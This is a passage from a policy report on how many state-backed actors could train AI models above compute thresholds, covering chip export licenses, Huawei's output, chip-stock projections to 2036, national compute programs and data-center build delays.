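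But a ministry's order would be small. At its 2026 rate, Nvidia produces the equivalent of 29,000 H100s in about eleven hours. A government could also buy older chips. Nvidia reportedly held 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, even as it had a backlog of 3.6 million orders for its Blackwell chips. Those H200s were enough for about 24 runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The shortage may therefore raise a government's costs and delay it by a year or so, but is unlikely to stop it from getting enough chips for a 10^26 run. A 10^27 run would need ten times as many chips, which would be harder to get.

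### Export licenses in December 2026

American export law applies to nearly all leading AI chips, including those made in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which sales need a license. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026. Malagon and colleagues tested Brazil and Mexico against a 50,000-chip ceiling, which matches the rule's allocation for most countries. With most of the rule rescinded, their result no longer depends on it.

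The rule that rescinded it also added new controls, which are described in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the details.

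| Buyer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most of Europe, Japan, South Korea | No license for ordinary purchases |
| Saudi Arabia, the UAE and other countries in certain BIS groups | License required |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | License required since November, except for qualifying American companies |
| China | License required; BIS reviews H200-class chips case by case |
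| Data centers anywhere that serve Chinese companies | License required above about 760 H100s |

The exception for American companies will probably lead some governments to rent compute instead of buying it. A Brazilian ministry now needs a license to import its own cluster, but a qualifying American cloud company can import the same chips without one, report the shipment and rent them out. This makes renting easier than owning in five countries, at least two of which, Brazil and Singapore, have public AI programs.

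In the last row, the exact limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it handles. An H100 has about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 chips. At 40% utilization, these would take more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. BIS counts linked data centers together, so a Chinese state-backed developer can't avoid the limit by splitting a run between connected sites. BIS (2026) had already clarified in May that a company headquartered in China needs a license for these chips even if it operates them abroad.

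Chinese companies can still apply to buy some older chips directly. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Exports may not exceed half the volume shipped to American customers, and the seller must certify that they don't reduce American supply. IFP estimates that the cap would allow up to a million chips, enough for about 34 runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, but doubts that newly made H200s could pass the supply test while all three inputs are scarce. Sales also depend on Chinese import approvals. Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China by early March, when it reportedly stopped to wait for those approvals and moved the manufacturing capacity to chips for American customers. It announced a restart later that month.

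For the Gulf states, licensing has meant negotiating with Washington over each large purchase. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the United States planned to sell 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to the United Arab Emirates in 2025. Each chip is more than twice as fast as an H100, so this sale alone would be enough for at least two training runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The need for a license is therefore a serious obstacle for governments that Washington distrusts, but it mainly adds delay and conditions for those it wants as partners.

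The US government is also promoting some exports. In April 2026 the Commerce Department opened applications for the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of American companies compete for federal support to sell foreign governments complete packages of chips, software and models. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) warns that many buyers want more control than such packages offer and fear that an American supplier could cut them off. The packages could put many more chips under government control. Whether they create state-backed actors able to cross a threshold depends on the contracts, because a government that buys access to a finished American model may have no right to train its own on the chips.

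### Huawei as the other supplier

A government that can't get a license might turn to Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely, even for 2025.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department (all Chinese makers) | 200,000 | – | – |
| SemiAnalysis | 200,000–300,000 | – | – |
| McGuire, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
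| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – |

McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, described his high case for 2025 as very aggressive, but Epoch AI later arrived at the same number. The sources differ partly over how many foreign parts Huawei had. TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. It projects 1.5 million chips for that year, of which only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM and half are designed for inference and use slower memory.

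Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei might make about a million in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year. If Chinese memory production grows very quickly, Huawei's output could reach 12 to 18 million in 2030.

These percentages matter for competition with the United States, but much less for fixed thresholds. On paper, 880,000 H100-equivalents could complete 30 runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That site could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 36 days at 40% utilization, or in 68 days at 21%. China has enough chips for several state-backed actors to cross 10^26, regardless of what Nvidia is allowed to sell there.

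Huawei's chips are probably less useful for training than their specifications suggest. Researchers at DeepSeek found that Huawei's 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100. DeepSeek also tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes such problems to unstable and badly documented software, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

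Huawei also has few chips to spare for foreign governments. Chinese companies want more than it can make, and McGuire found no evidence that a Chinese company owned and operated any large AI cluster abroad. Before 2030, Huawei will probably add to the count of state-backed actors mainly within China. After that, it could become an alternative supplier for governments that the United States refuses to supply, if Chinese memory production grows as planned.

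### How large the stock could be by 2036

If the stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be about 150,000 times larger in ten years, which the world could not afford. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, or about 14-fold over ten years, so annual spending would have to grow about 11,000-fold to make up the rest. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product. An 11,000-fold increase would bring it to about a hundred times today's gross world product.

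Growth will slow long before then. In June Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to rely more on borrowing or reserves. There will also soon be few phone chips left for AI chips to displace. Any further growth in wafers will then require new plants and more extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Europe 2031 expects about 700 of these machines to exist by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI, the chips they produced between 2026 and 2031 could draw 390 to 430 gigawatts in total. Europe 2031 itself forecasts about 370 gigawatts for 2031, up from 30 at the start of 2026, with annual growth falling from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold.

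*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), an older forecast, also predicted a slowdown, though its estimates have been too low so far. It predicted 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 and 40 million for the end of 2026, compared with about 20 million and 55 million in the figures above. Dean expected limits on wafers to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027, with improvements in each chip adding to that growth.

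The three paths below start from 55 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and count every chip sold, including those that owners later retire.

| Path | Assumption | End of 2031 | End of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Makers add 35 million a year, as in 2026 | 230 million | 400 million |
| Middle | All makers add 150 million in 2028; spending then stays flat while chips improve by 30% a year | 1.1 billion | 5 billion |
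| High | 370 gigawatts at the end of 2031, then 1.25-fold growth a year in power; compute per watt improves by a third each year | 1.4 billion | 17 billion |

The low path describes a long slump in which additions stay constant and, because chips keep improving, spending falls by almost a quarter every year. If owners also retired chips after six years, only about 210 million would still be in use in 2036. A war over Taiwan could reduce the stock further, since almost all leading AI chips depend on TSMC.

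The middle path uses Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia could produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, scaled up to include other chipmakers. It requires spending to reach about $2.5 trillion a year and stay there, which is conceivable if AI revenue keeps growing. The high path is possible, but a forecast should not rely on it, because it ends with more than 1,100 gigawatts of AI data centers, which at full load would use about a third of the electricity the world now generates.

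Countries' shares of the world's AI chips may change less than the total number of chips. Europe 2031 expects the United States to have slightly under 70% of the world's AI power capacity in 2031, China about 15%, Europe about 5% and everyone else about 11%. If organizations outside the United States and China controlled only 5% of the chip stock in 2036, they would still have 20 million H100-equivalents on the low path, enough for about 700 runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, or 70 of 10^27. A worldwide chip shortage is therefore unlikely to keep governments below either threshold in 2036. A frontier-relative threshold would be much harder to cross, because a country whose share of the world's chips stays the same gets no closer to it as the total grows.

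## What national compute programs have announced and built

The most complete list of governments' AI projects is the Sovereign AI Index, which CNAS launched in April 2026 and updated in August. The index's main page, CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, defines a sovereign AI project as a government-backed initiative with material public investment in domestic compute, models or data and an explicit link to national strategic interests. By June, 184 projects met this definition. About 59% are infrastructure (data centers, supercomputers, chip clusters and programs that give researchers time on them), 32% are models and 9% are datasets.

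The projects belong to 67 countries and the EU, up from 16 governments in 2023, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Governments started 41 of the projects in the first half of 2026, and four-fifths of those were for infrastructure. Ten countries joined the list in those six months, including Ghana, Nepal and Papua New Guinea, but 40% of the countries on the list back only one project. CNAS compares the 67 countries with the GDP of the world outside the United States and China, so it appears to leave those two out. A count of state-backed actors has to include them.

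CNAS also totals the public money that governments disclose. The ten largest spenders account for about 90% of it, and the UAE and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. These totals combine roadmaps, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the underlying documents don't consistently separate them. The totals are good enough to rank governments roughly, but not to estimate how many chips any of them has.

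Outside the top ten, disclosed totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars. At the prices given earlier, $300 million buys about 6,000 to 12,000 H100s, which could do 2 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A government with that budget could therefore cross the EU's upper threshold if it spent all the money on one cluster.

Many projects are far smaller than this. The University of Cape Town's African Compute Initiative has an infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million. That would buy 90 to 175 H100s if chips were the only expense, enough for at most 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days. France's Adastra2, a section of a national supercomputer, has 112 AMD chips, each about as fast as an H100, and could perform 4 × 10^23 FLOP in the same time. Each of these counts as one project, as does Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud, which has more than 35 times as many chips as Adastra2, and faster ones.

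Most of the machines depend on American companies. More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The US government can therefore delay most programs by withholding export licenses.

That dependence also gives governments a reason to keep building. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licenses before offering its two most advanced models to any foreign person (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski still doubt that more than a handful of states can build a full AI capability.

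### One machine in detail

Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud is a convenient example of how to get from an entry in the index to a threshold. The emirate's Department of Government Enablement sponsors it and Oracle operates it. CNAS lists it as operational, with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but gives neither the exact model nor its speed. If the chips perform like B200s, each is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, and 4,000 of them equal about 9,200 H100s. At 40% utilization over 100 days, they could do

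9,200 × 3.4 × 10^21 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is three times the EU's upper threshold and a little under a third of the American one. At the 21% utilization that SK Telecom achieved, the figure falls to 1.6 × 10^25, still above the EU's upper threshold. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 would take more than ten months at 40% utilization and about 20 months at 21%.

The calculation assumes that the whole machine is used only for training for 100 days. Abu Dhabi bought it for government services and regulated industries, which need it every day. With a third of the chips, a 100-day run would barely reach 10^25 at 40% utilization and fall well short at 21%.

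The cloud also shows why budgets are a poor guide to hardware. CNAS gives its budget as $3.54 billion, but 9,200 H100-equivalents should cost between $220 million and $440 million, so dividing the budget by the price of a chip would overstate the hardware at least eightfold. Most of the money presumably pays for other parts of the emirate's digital plans.

### The Gulf

The UAE's main project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the American and Emirati presidents launched in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's launch announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate.

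As of 26 October, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still expected in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Later phases are less certain because Iran began firing missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbors early in 2026. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Four of them expected a network of sites across the country instead of one campus. Officials were also considering air defenses and underground halls. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

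Dividing a site's power by the power needed per chip, including the chip's share of the building's power use, gives the number of chips the site can hold. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, puts OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at about 100,000 Nvidia GB200s and a little over 200 megawatts, or roughly 2 kilowatts per chip. Saudi Arabia's latest plan implies about 3 kilowatts. At 2 to 3 kilowatts per chip, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would hold 65,000 to 100,000 chips, enough for 5 to 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The full gigawatt could pass 10^27 FLOP in the same time.

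The UAE would be able to train on little of this, since American companies will operate the cluster. The planned 2025 sale of GB300s may be a better guide to G42's own capacity. If G42 kept all the chips, they would be enough for at least two training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

Saudi Arabia has announced more computing capacity than it has running. It is building mainly through Humain, a company owned by its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. By early September, a Humain system of AMD MI355X chips was serving customers, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). Humain, AMD and Cisco plan to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027 and reach up to 1 gigawatt by 2030.

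In October Humain also announced up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives the company's estimate of about 27,000 chips, with the first due in the last quarter of 2026 and a newer generation, Vera Rubin, in 2027. If all of them were only as fast as B200s, they could do about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. But The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. That leaves Humain about 11,000 chips, which could do about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in the same time, slightly less than the American threshold. Rubin chips are faster than B200s, so they might bring the total up to the threshold.

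Humain's construction plans are much larger than its chip orders. Work has begun on the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea (MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026)). In October, Humain was seeking bids for another 100-megawatt site, in Riyadh (MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026)). It has picked a contractor for the infrastructure of a 6-gigawatt campus, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026).

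Its borrowing is similarly lopsided. In November a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $293 million for about 25 megawatts of chips and up to $373 million for grid connections that could serve 1 gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The connections could supply forty times the power the chips will use. Connections take longest, so it makes sense to begin with them, but they are not evidence that Humain will have 1 gigawatt of computing.

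### Europe's gigafactories

The EU wants up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large computing centers that private consortia would build with public support. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*, up to four smaller sites would start with 25,000 advanced chips each and grow to 75,000. Up to three larger sites would start with at least 40,000 each and grow to at least 100,000.

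A new site with 25,000 chips would match the size of Germany's JUPITER, currently Europe's most powerful AI machine, which uses chips of the H100 generation. The new site could do about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days with similar chips, or 2 × 10^26 with Blackwells. In the same time, a site with 100,000 Blackwells would reach 8 × 10^26, and one with 100,000 chips three times as fast as an H100 would pass 10^27. Chips that fast will probably be the normal choice by the time these sites open.

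*Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) describes only about €1 billion of the advertised €30 billion as committed. In the first phase, the EU would pay up to €100 million for each smaller site and €200 million for each larger one, which also adds up to €1 billion. Member states are to match the EU's contributions. Most of the public money will come from the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), the joint body that runs Europe's public supercomputers.

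Private investors would have to supply about €20 billion of the €30 billion. The Commission expects each site to cost at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Public bodies would mainly buy computing time. If they received a third of the chips, in line with their share of the funding, they would get about 33,000 at a site with 100,000 Blackwells, and private tenants would use the rest. Those 33,000 chips would be enough for 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

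Bids for the AI gigafactories were due on 12 November. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December because no one had bid, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) then moved the deadline for the smaller sites to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures. The deadline for the larger sites stayed at 3 December.

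Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton are preparing a joint Nordic-Baltic bid for an AI gigafactory, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026). Spain's bid includes a state technology agency, the Catalan government, Telefónica, Santander and others, but it was far from ready in September, according to Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026).

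Eighteen member states have signed the purchasing agreement for the gigafactories, but since a joint project counts only once, they are not eighteen actors.

### National machines in Europe, Asia and Canada

Smaller public machines matter more for the count today because many are running. The chip counts for the national machines below come from announcements between 2024 and early 2026, so some of these programs will have grown since.

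JUPITER, at the Jülich research center, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia GH200s, each containing one H100-class chip. EuroHPC and Germany paid for it. The whole machine could do 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days and reach 10^26 in four months, but hundreds of research projects share it.

In Finland, EuroHPC and a group of partner states own LUMI, which has about 11,900 older AMD chips and could do 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Its successor, LUMI-AI, is due in the second half of 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*, reports that EuroHPC and six countries are paying for it and that Bull, which the French state bought in March, will build it. LUMI-AI should have about ten times LUMI's AI capacity, which, taken literally, would allow 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. But at the H100 prices used earlier, €388 million would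 buy only 9,000 to 19,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 3 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP in the same period. Newer chips are cheaper for their speed, which could explain part of the gap, but the tenfold figure may also rely on a lower-precision number format, so it is unclear whether LUMI-AI could reach 10^26 FLOP.

France's best-known public AI machine, Jean Zay, had about 1,450 H100s after its last large extension, too few to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. France has also promised to order €100 million of computing time from any gigafactory built in the country. At the late-November rental price, that would pay for about 5,000 B200s for 100 days, or 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The government wants the time for hospitals, research and public administration, but the order would be large enough for a training run above the EU's threshold.

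Britain's Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 GH200s, enough for 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The British government gives its speed as 21 "AI exaflops". This is four times its 16-bit speed, because the unit uses 8-bit arithmetic and assumes that the chips can skip half of the operations. The government plans 420 AI exaflops of public capacity by 2030, equivalent to about 109,000 H100s. That would be enough for 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days if the sites could work together.

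Japan's disclosed spending is comparable to the UAE's, but much of it subsidizes private cloud companies. ABCI 3.0, which belongs to the national research institute AIST, has 6,128 H200s and could support a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. FugakuNEXT, Japan's next national supercomputer, is due around 2030.

South Korea has moved faster than most countries. In 2025 its science ministry paid three cloud companies to install about 13,000 chips, roughly 10,000 of them B200s. Together the chips could do 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, though no company has more than about two-thirds of that capacity. The ministry plans to have up to 50,000 of Nvidia's newer chips, enough for 4 × 10^26 FLOP in the same time.

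India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country. Its national AI mission lists about 38,000 chips, but these belong to private providers, are spread across many sites, and include several slower types. A more useful number is the 4,096 H100s the mission allotted to Sarvam AI. Those chips could perform 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. In February 2026 the government promised another 20,000 chips.

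Canada and Taiwan have less computing power in operation. Canada's public research clusters have at most several hundred H100s each. The federal government has set aside up to C$705 million for a public supercomputer, which would buy 10,000 to 21,000 H100s if all of it were spent on chips. Taiwan's national computing center has installed or ordered about 1,700 H200s and 144 Blackwells. A larger project, which Foxconn and the Taiwanese government announced with Nvidia in 2025, would have 10,000 Blackwells.

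### The United States and China

The US government already owns a machine that could do a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. It has about 44,500 AMD MI300As and could do 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization, or in six months at 21%.

The Energy Department plans more public capacity under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to apply AI to science in the department's laboratories. Its largest announced machine, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory, is to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia and Oracle are partners in Solstice, so Argonne will probably share its computing time with them.

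China is harder to assess, because the state has many ways of directing chips that it doesn't own. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, opened a center in Hohhot in 2024 with about 20,000 AI chips and a stated 16-bit speed of 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP per second. The center could do 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is only a lower bound for China, because Huawei's nearby center in Inner Mongolia has about twelve times the capacity, and a ministry could presumably arrange to use it.

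### What each program could reach

The table assumes 40% utilization and one 100-day training run using all the compute of a machine or program. At 21% utilization, the FLOP figures would fall by almost half. Where the chip type is uncertain, the lower figure assumes H100s and the higher one assumes B200s.

| Program | Running now | FLOP in 100 days | Planned | FLOP in 100 days | Highest threshold, now → planned |
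|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi sovereign cloud | 4,000 Blackwells | 3 × 10^25 | – | – | 10^25 |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | – | – | 65,000–100,000 Blackwells, end of 2026 | 5–8 × 10^26 | none → 10^26 |
| Saudi Arabia, Humain | AMD system, size unknown | – | 27,000 Nvidia chips, 2026–27 | 2 × 10^26 (own share 9 × 10^25) | unknown → 10^25 or 10^26 |
| EU gigafactory, smaller type | – | – | 25,000, later 75,000 | 0.9–2 × 10^26, later 3–6 × 10^26 | none → 10^26 |
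| EU gigafactory, larger type | – | – | 40,000, later 100,000 | 1–3 × 10^26, later 3–8 × 10^26 | none → 10^26 |
| Finland, LUMI and LUMI-AI | 11,900 MI250Xs | 1.6 × 10^25 | LUMI-AI, late 2027 | 0.3–1.6 × 10^26 | 10^25 → 10^25 or 10^26 |
| Germany, JUPITER | 24,000 GH200s | 8 × 10^25 | – | – | 10^25 |
| France, Jean Zay | 1,450 H100s | 5 × 10^24 | €100 million of rented time | 4 × 10^25 | 10^23 → 10^25 |
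| UK, Isambard-AI | 5,448 GH200s | 1.9 × 10^25 | 20 times as much by 2030 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^25 → 10^26 |
| Japan, ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 H200s | 2 × 10^25 | FugakuNEXT, about 2030 | – | 10^25 |
| South Korea, science ministry | 13,000, mostly B200s | 9 × 10^25 | 50,000 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^25 → 10^26 |
| India, Sarvam's allotment | 4,096 H100s | 1.4 × 10^25 | 20,000 more in the national pool | 0.7–1.6 × 10^26 | 10^25 → 10^25 or 10^26 |
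| Canada | Several hundred H100s per site | 1–2 × 10^24 | C$705 million supercomputer | 4–7 × 10^25 | 10^23 → 10^25 |
| Taiwan | 1,700 H200s, 144 Blackwells | 7 × 10^24 | 10,000 Blackwells | 8 × 10^25 | 10^23 → 10^25 |
| US, El Capitan and Solstice | 44,500 MI300As | 1.5 × 10^26 | 100,000 Blackwells | 8 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| China, China Mobile in Hohhot | 20,000 | 2.3 × 10^25 | – | – | 10^25 |

Nine of these programs have enough chips today for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but only the American one has enough for 10^26. If every plan succeeded, most of the programs would reach 10^26. No single machine with a published chip count would reach 10^27 in 100 days, although Stargate UAE could if G42 completes the full gigawatt.

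### Why programs slip

Phillips-Robins and colleagues have the best evidence on how long large data centers take to build. They modeled the same 100-megawatt data center, filled with GB200s, in ten countries over twelve years. For each country, they estimated construction costs, electricity prices, taxes, revenue and the time from announcement to first operation. They averaged two cases, one in which the owner waits for a grid connection and one in which the owner generates its own power until the connection is ready.

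| Country | Months to first operation | First chips running if announced in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 22 | October 2028 |
| United States | 24 | December 2028 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | October 2029 |
| South Korea | 40 | April 2030 |
| Germany | 42 | June 2030 |

Most of the other five countries take two to three years. As a simplification, the model adds another twelve months for every country to reach full capacity.

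The quality of the evidence behind these estimates varies by country. For the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues had dates for 20 large projects, which averaged 13 months with on-site power and 25 months on the grid. They raised these averages to 18 and 30 months because queues for grid connections are growing and the sample probably favored fast projects. For India's grid, they relied mainly on two projects by one company. They rate their confidence outside the United States as moderate to low, so the ranking of countries is more reliable than the exact number of months.

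In the model, a year's delay costs a typical American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost about $440 million. Most of the loss from delay comes from chip-hours that the owner would have sold at about $10 each. A ministry that wants chips for its own models has no such sales to lose, so it can tolerate delays that would drive away a company. The gigafactories are more vulnerable to delays, because private investors are supposed to provide two-thirds of the money and could build sooner elsewhere.

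Delay also matters less for crossing a fixed threshold than for keeping up with the frontier. A government that gets its 30,000 chips two years late can still train a model with 10^26 FLOP, and if it also ordered them late, they will be faster.

The baseline estimate for the UAE leaves out the war with Iran, so the study adds two scenarios. In a short war, construction takes six months longer, building costs other than computing equipment rise by 10%, and insurance costs 0.5% of the investment each year. The UAE site would then be worth 1.7% less than an American one. In a long war, construction takes a year longer, the same building costs rise by 20%, and insurance costs 1% a year. The site would then be worth 7.8% less than an American one, and the UAE would fall from first place to sixth. Neither result would make a determined government give up. However, the scenarios include only delays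 and higher costs, not direct attacks on data centers. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two of Amazon's data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain.

Stargate UAE was announced in May 2025, so the 22-month estimate puts its first operation in March 2027, a few months later than planned. The short-war scenario delays this to September 2027, and the long-war scenario delays it to March 2028.

The model usually measures time from a company's announcement of a project, when the company normally already has a permit and the money. It therefore leaves out a delay that governments face before that point. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in gigafactories in June 2025. Nvidia chips began arriving in Abilene that same month, and about 100,000 were there by December. The Commission will probably sign its first contracts in 2027, about two years after it received the expressions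 of interest, and the winners then have at most 18 months to start operating. The official target of mid-2028 already looks too early. At Germany's typical pace, a site with a contract from mid-2027 would open at the end of 2030.

South Korea avoided most of these delays by putting its chips in cloud companies' existing data centers. Any government could do the same for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, which needs little power, so construction delays matter mainly for the higher thresholds.

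### A discount for announced capacity

A forecast should count only a share of the chips each project has announced, depending on how far the project has got. The shares below are judgments based on the cases above, not measured rates, and readers who disagree can change them.

| Stage in December 2026 | Delay to add to the official date | Chance of running by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Running | None | 100% |
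| Under construction, with chips ordered or licensed | 6 months, or 12 in the Gulf | 85% |
| Money and site agreed, construction not started | 12 months | 70% |
| Out to tender, or only partly funded | 18–24 months | 50% |
| Ambition without a full budget | No useful date | 15% |

These probabilities are for whether a project exists, so they reduce the number of projects, not their size. With a 50% chance each, three or four of the seven gigafactories would be running by the end of 2031, each with enough Blackwell-class chips for 10^26. Halving the size of all seven sites instead would leave the smaller ones at around 10^26 or below, which is a less likely outcome.

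The choice of discount makes little difference for the Gulf. Even 15% of Humain's 6-gigawatt campus would be 900 megawatts, or about 290,000 chips at Humain's own ratio of power to chips, which could do more than 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. The Gulf count depends instead on how many of the chips American customers rent. The discount affects the count most for governments with a single planned machine, such as Canada and Taiwan, because each has nothing else that could reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

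The share of a machine that one training run can get matters more than either kind of delay. India allotted Sarvam about a tenth of the chips in its national pool. If other governments gave one run the same share of their machines, nearly all the running machines in the table would fall below 10^25 over 100 days. El Capitan would still reach 1.5 × 10^25, and Sarvam's allotment would not change because it is already a share of the pool. If a run got a third of each machine, JUPITER and South Korea's chips would well exceed 10^25 and Abu Dhabi's cloud would just reach it, but the British, Finnish, Japanese and Chinese machines would still fall short. A government with 5,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents can therefore cross the EU's threshold only if it gives one model most of its machine for months, or a smaller part for a year or more.

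## Which state-backed developers have trained large models, and why most have not

Far fewer state-backed developers have trained a model with 10^25 FLOP than have the chips to do it. Saudi Aramco is the only known case outside China, and the evidence for it is thin. The table lists the largest models from state-backed or government-sponsored developers outside China, with training compute estimated as six times active parameters times training tokens. The developers published both the parameter and token counts, except where noted in the last column.

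| Developer and model | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Share of 10^25 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, Aramco Metabrain | 250 billion | 7 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 | 110% | Company announcement only |
| Switzerland, Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | Disclosed |
| UAE, K2-V2 | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10^24 | 50% | Disclosed |
| UAE, Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 38% | Disclosed |
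| UAE, Falcon-H1 | 34 billion | 18 trillion | 3.7 × 10^24 | 37% | Disclosed |
| South Korea, LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 | 37 of 750 billion | 10–20 trillion | 2–4 × 10^24 | 20–40% | Tokens assumed |
| Spain, ALIA-40B | 40 billion | 9.4 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 | 23% | Disclosed |
| Japan, LLM-jp-3 | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22% | Disclosed |
| South Korea, SK Telecom's A.X K1 | 33 of 519 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | 20% | Disclosed |
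| South Korea, SK Telecom's A.X K2 | 33 of 688 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 | 16% | Disclosed |
| India, Sarvam's 105B model | about 10 of 105 billion | 12 trillion | 7 × 10^23 | 7% | Disclosed |
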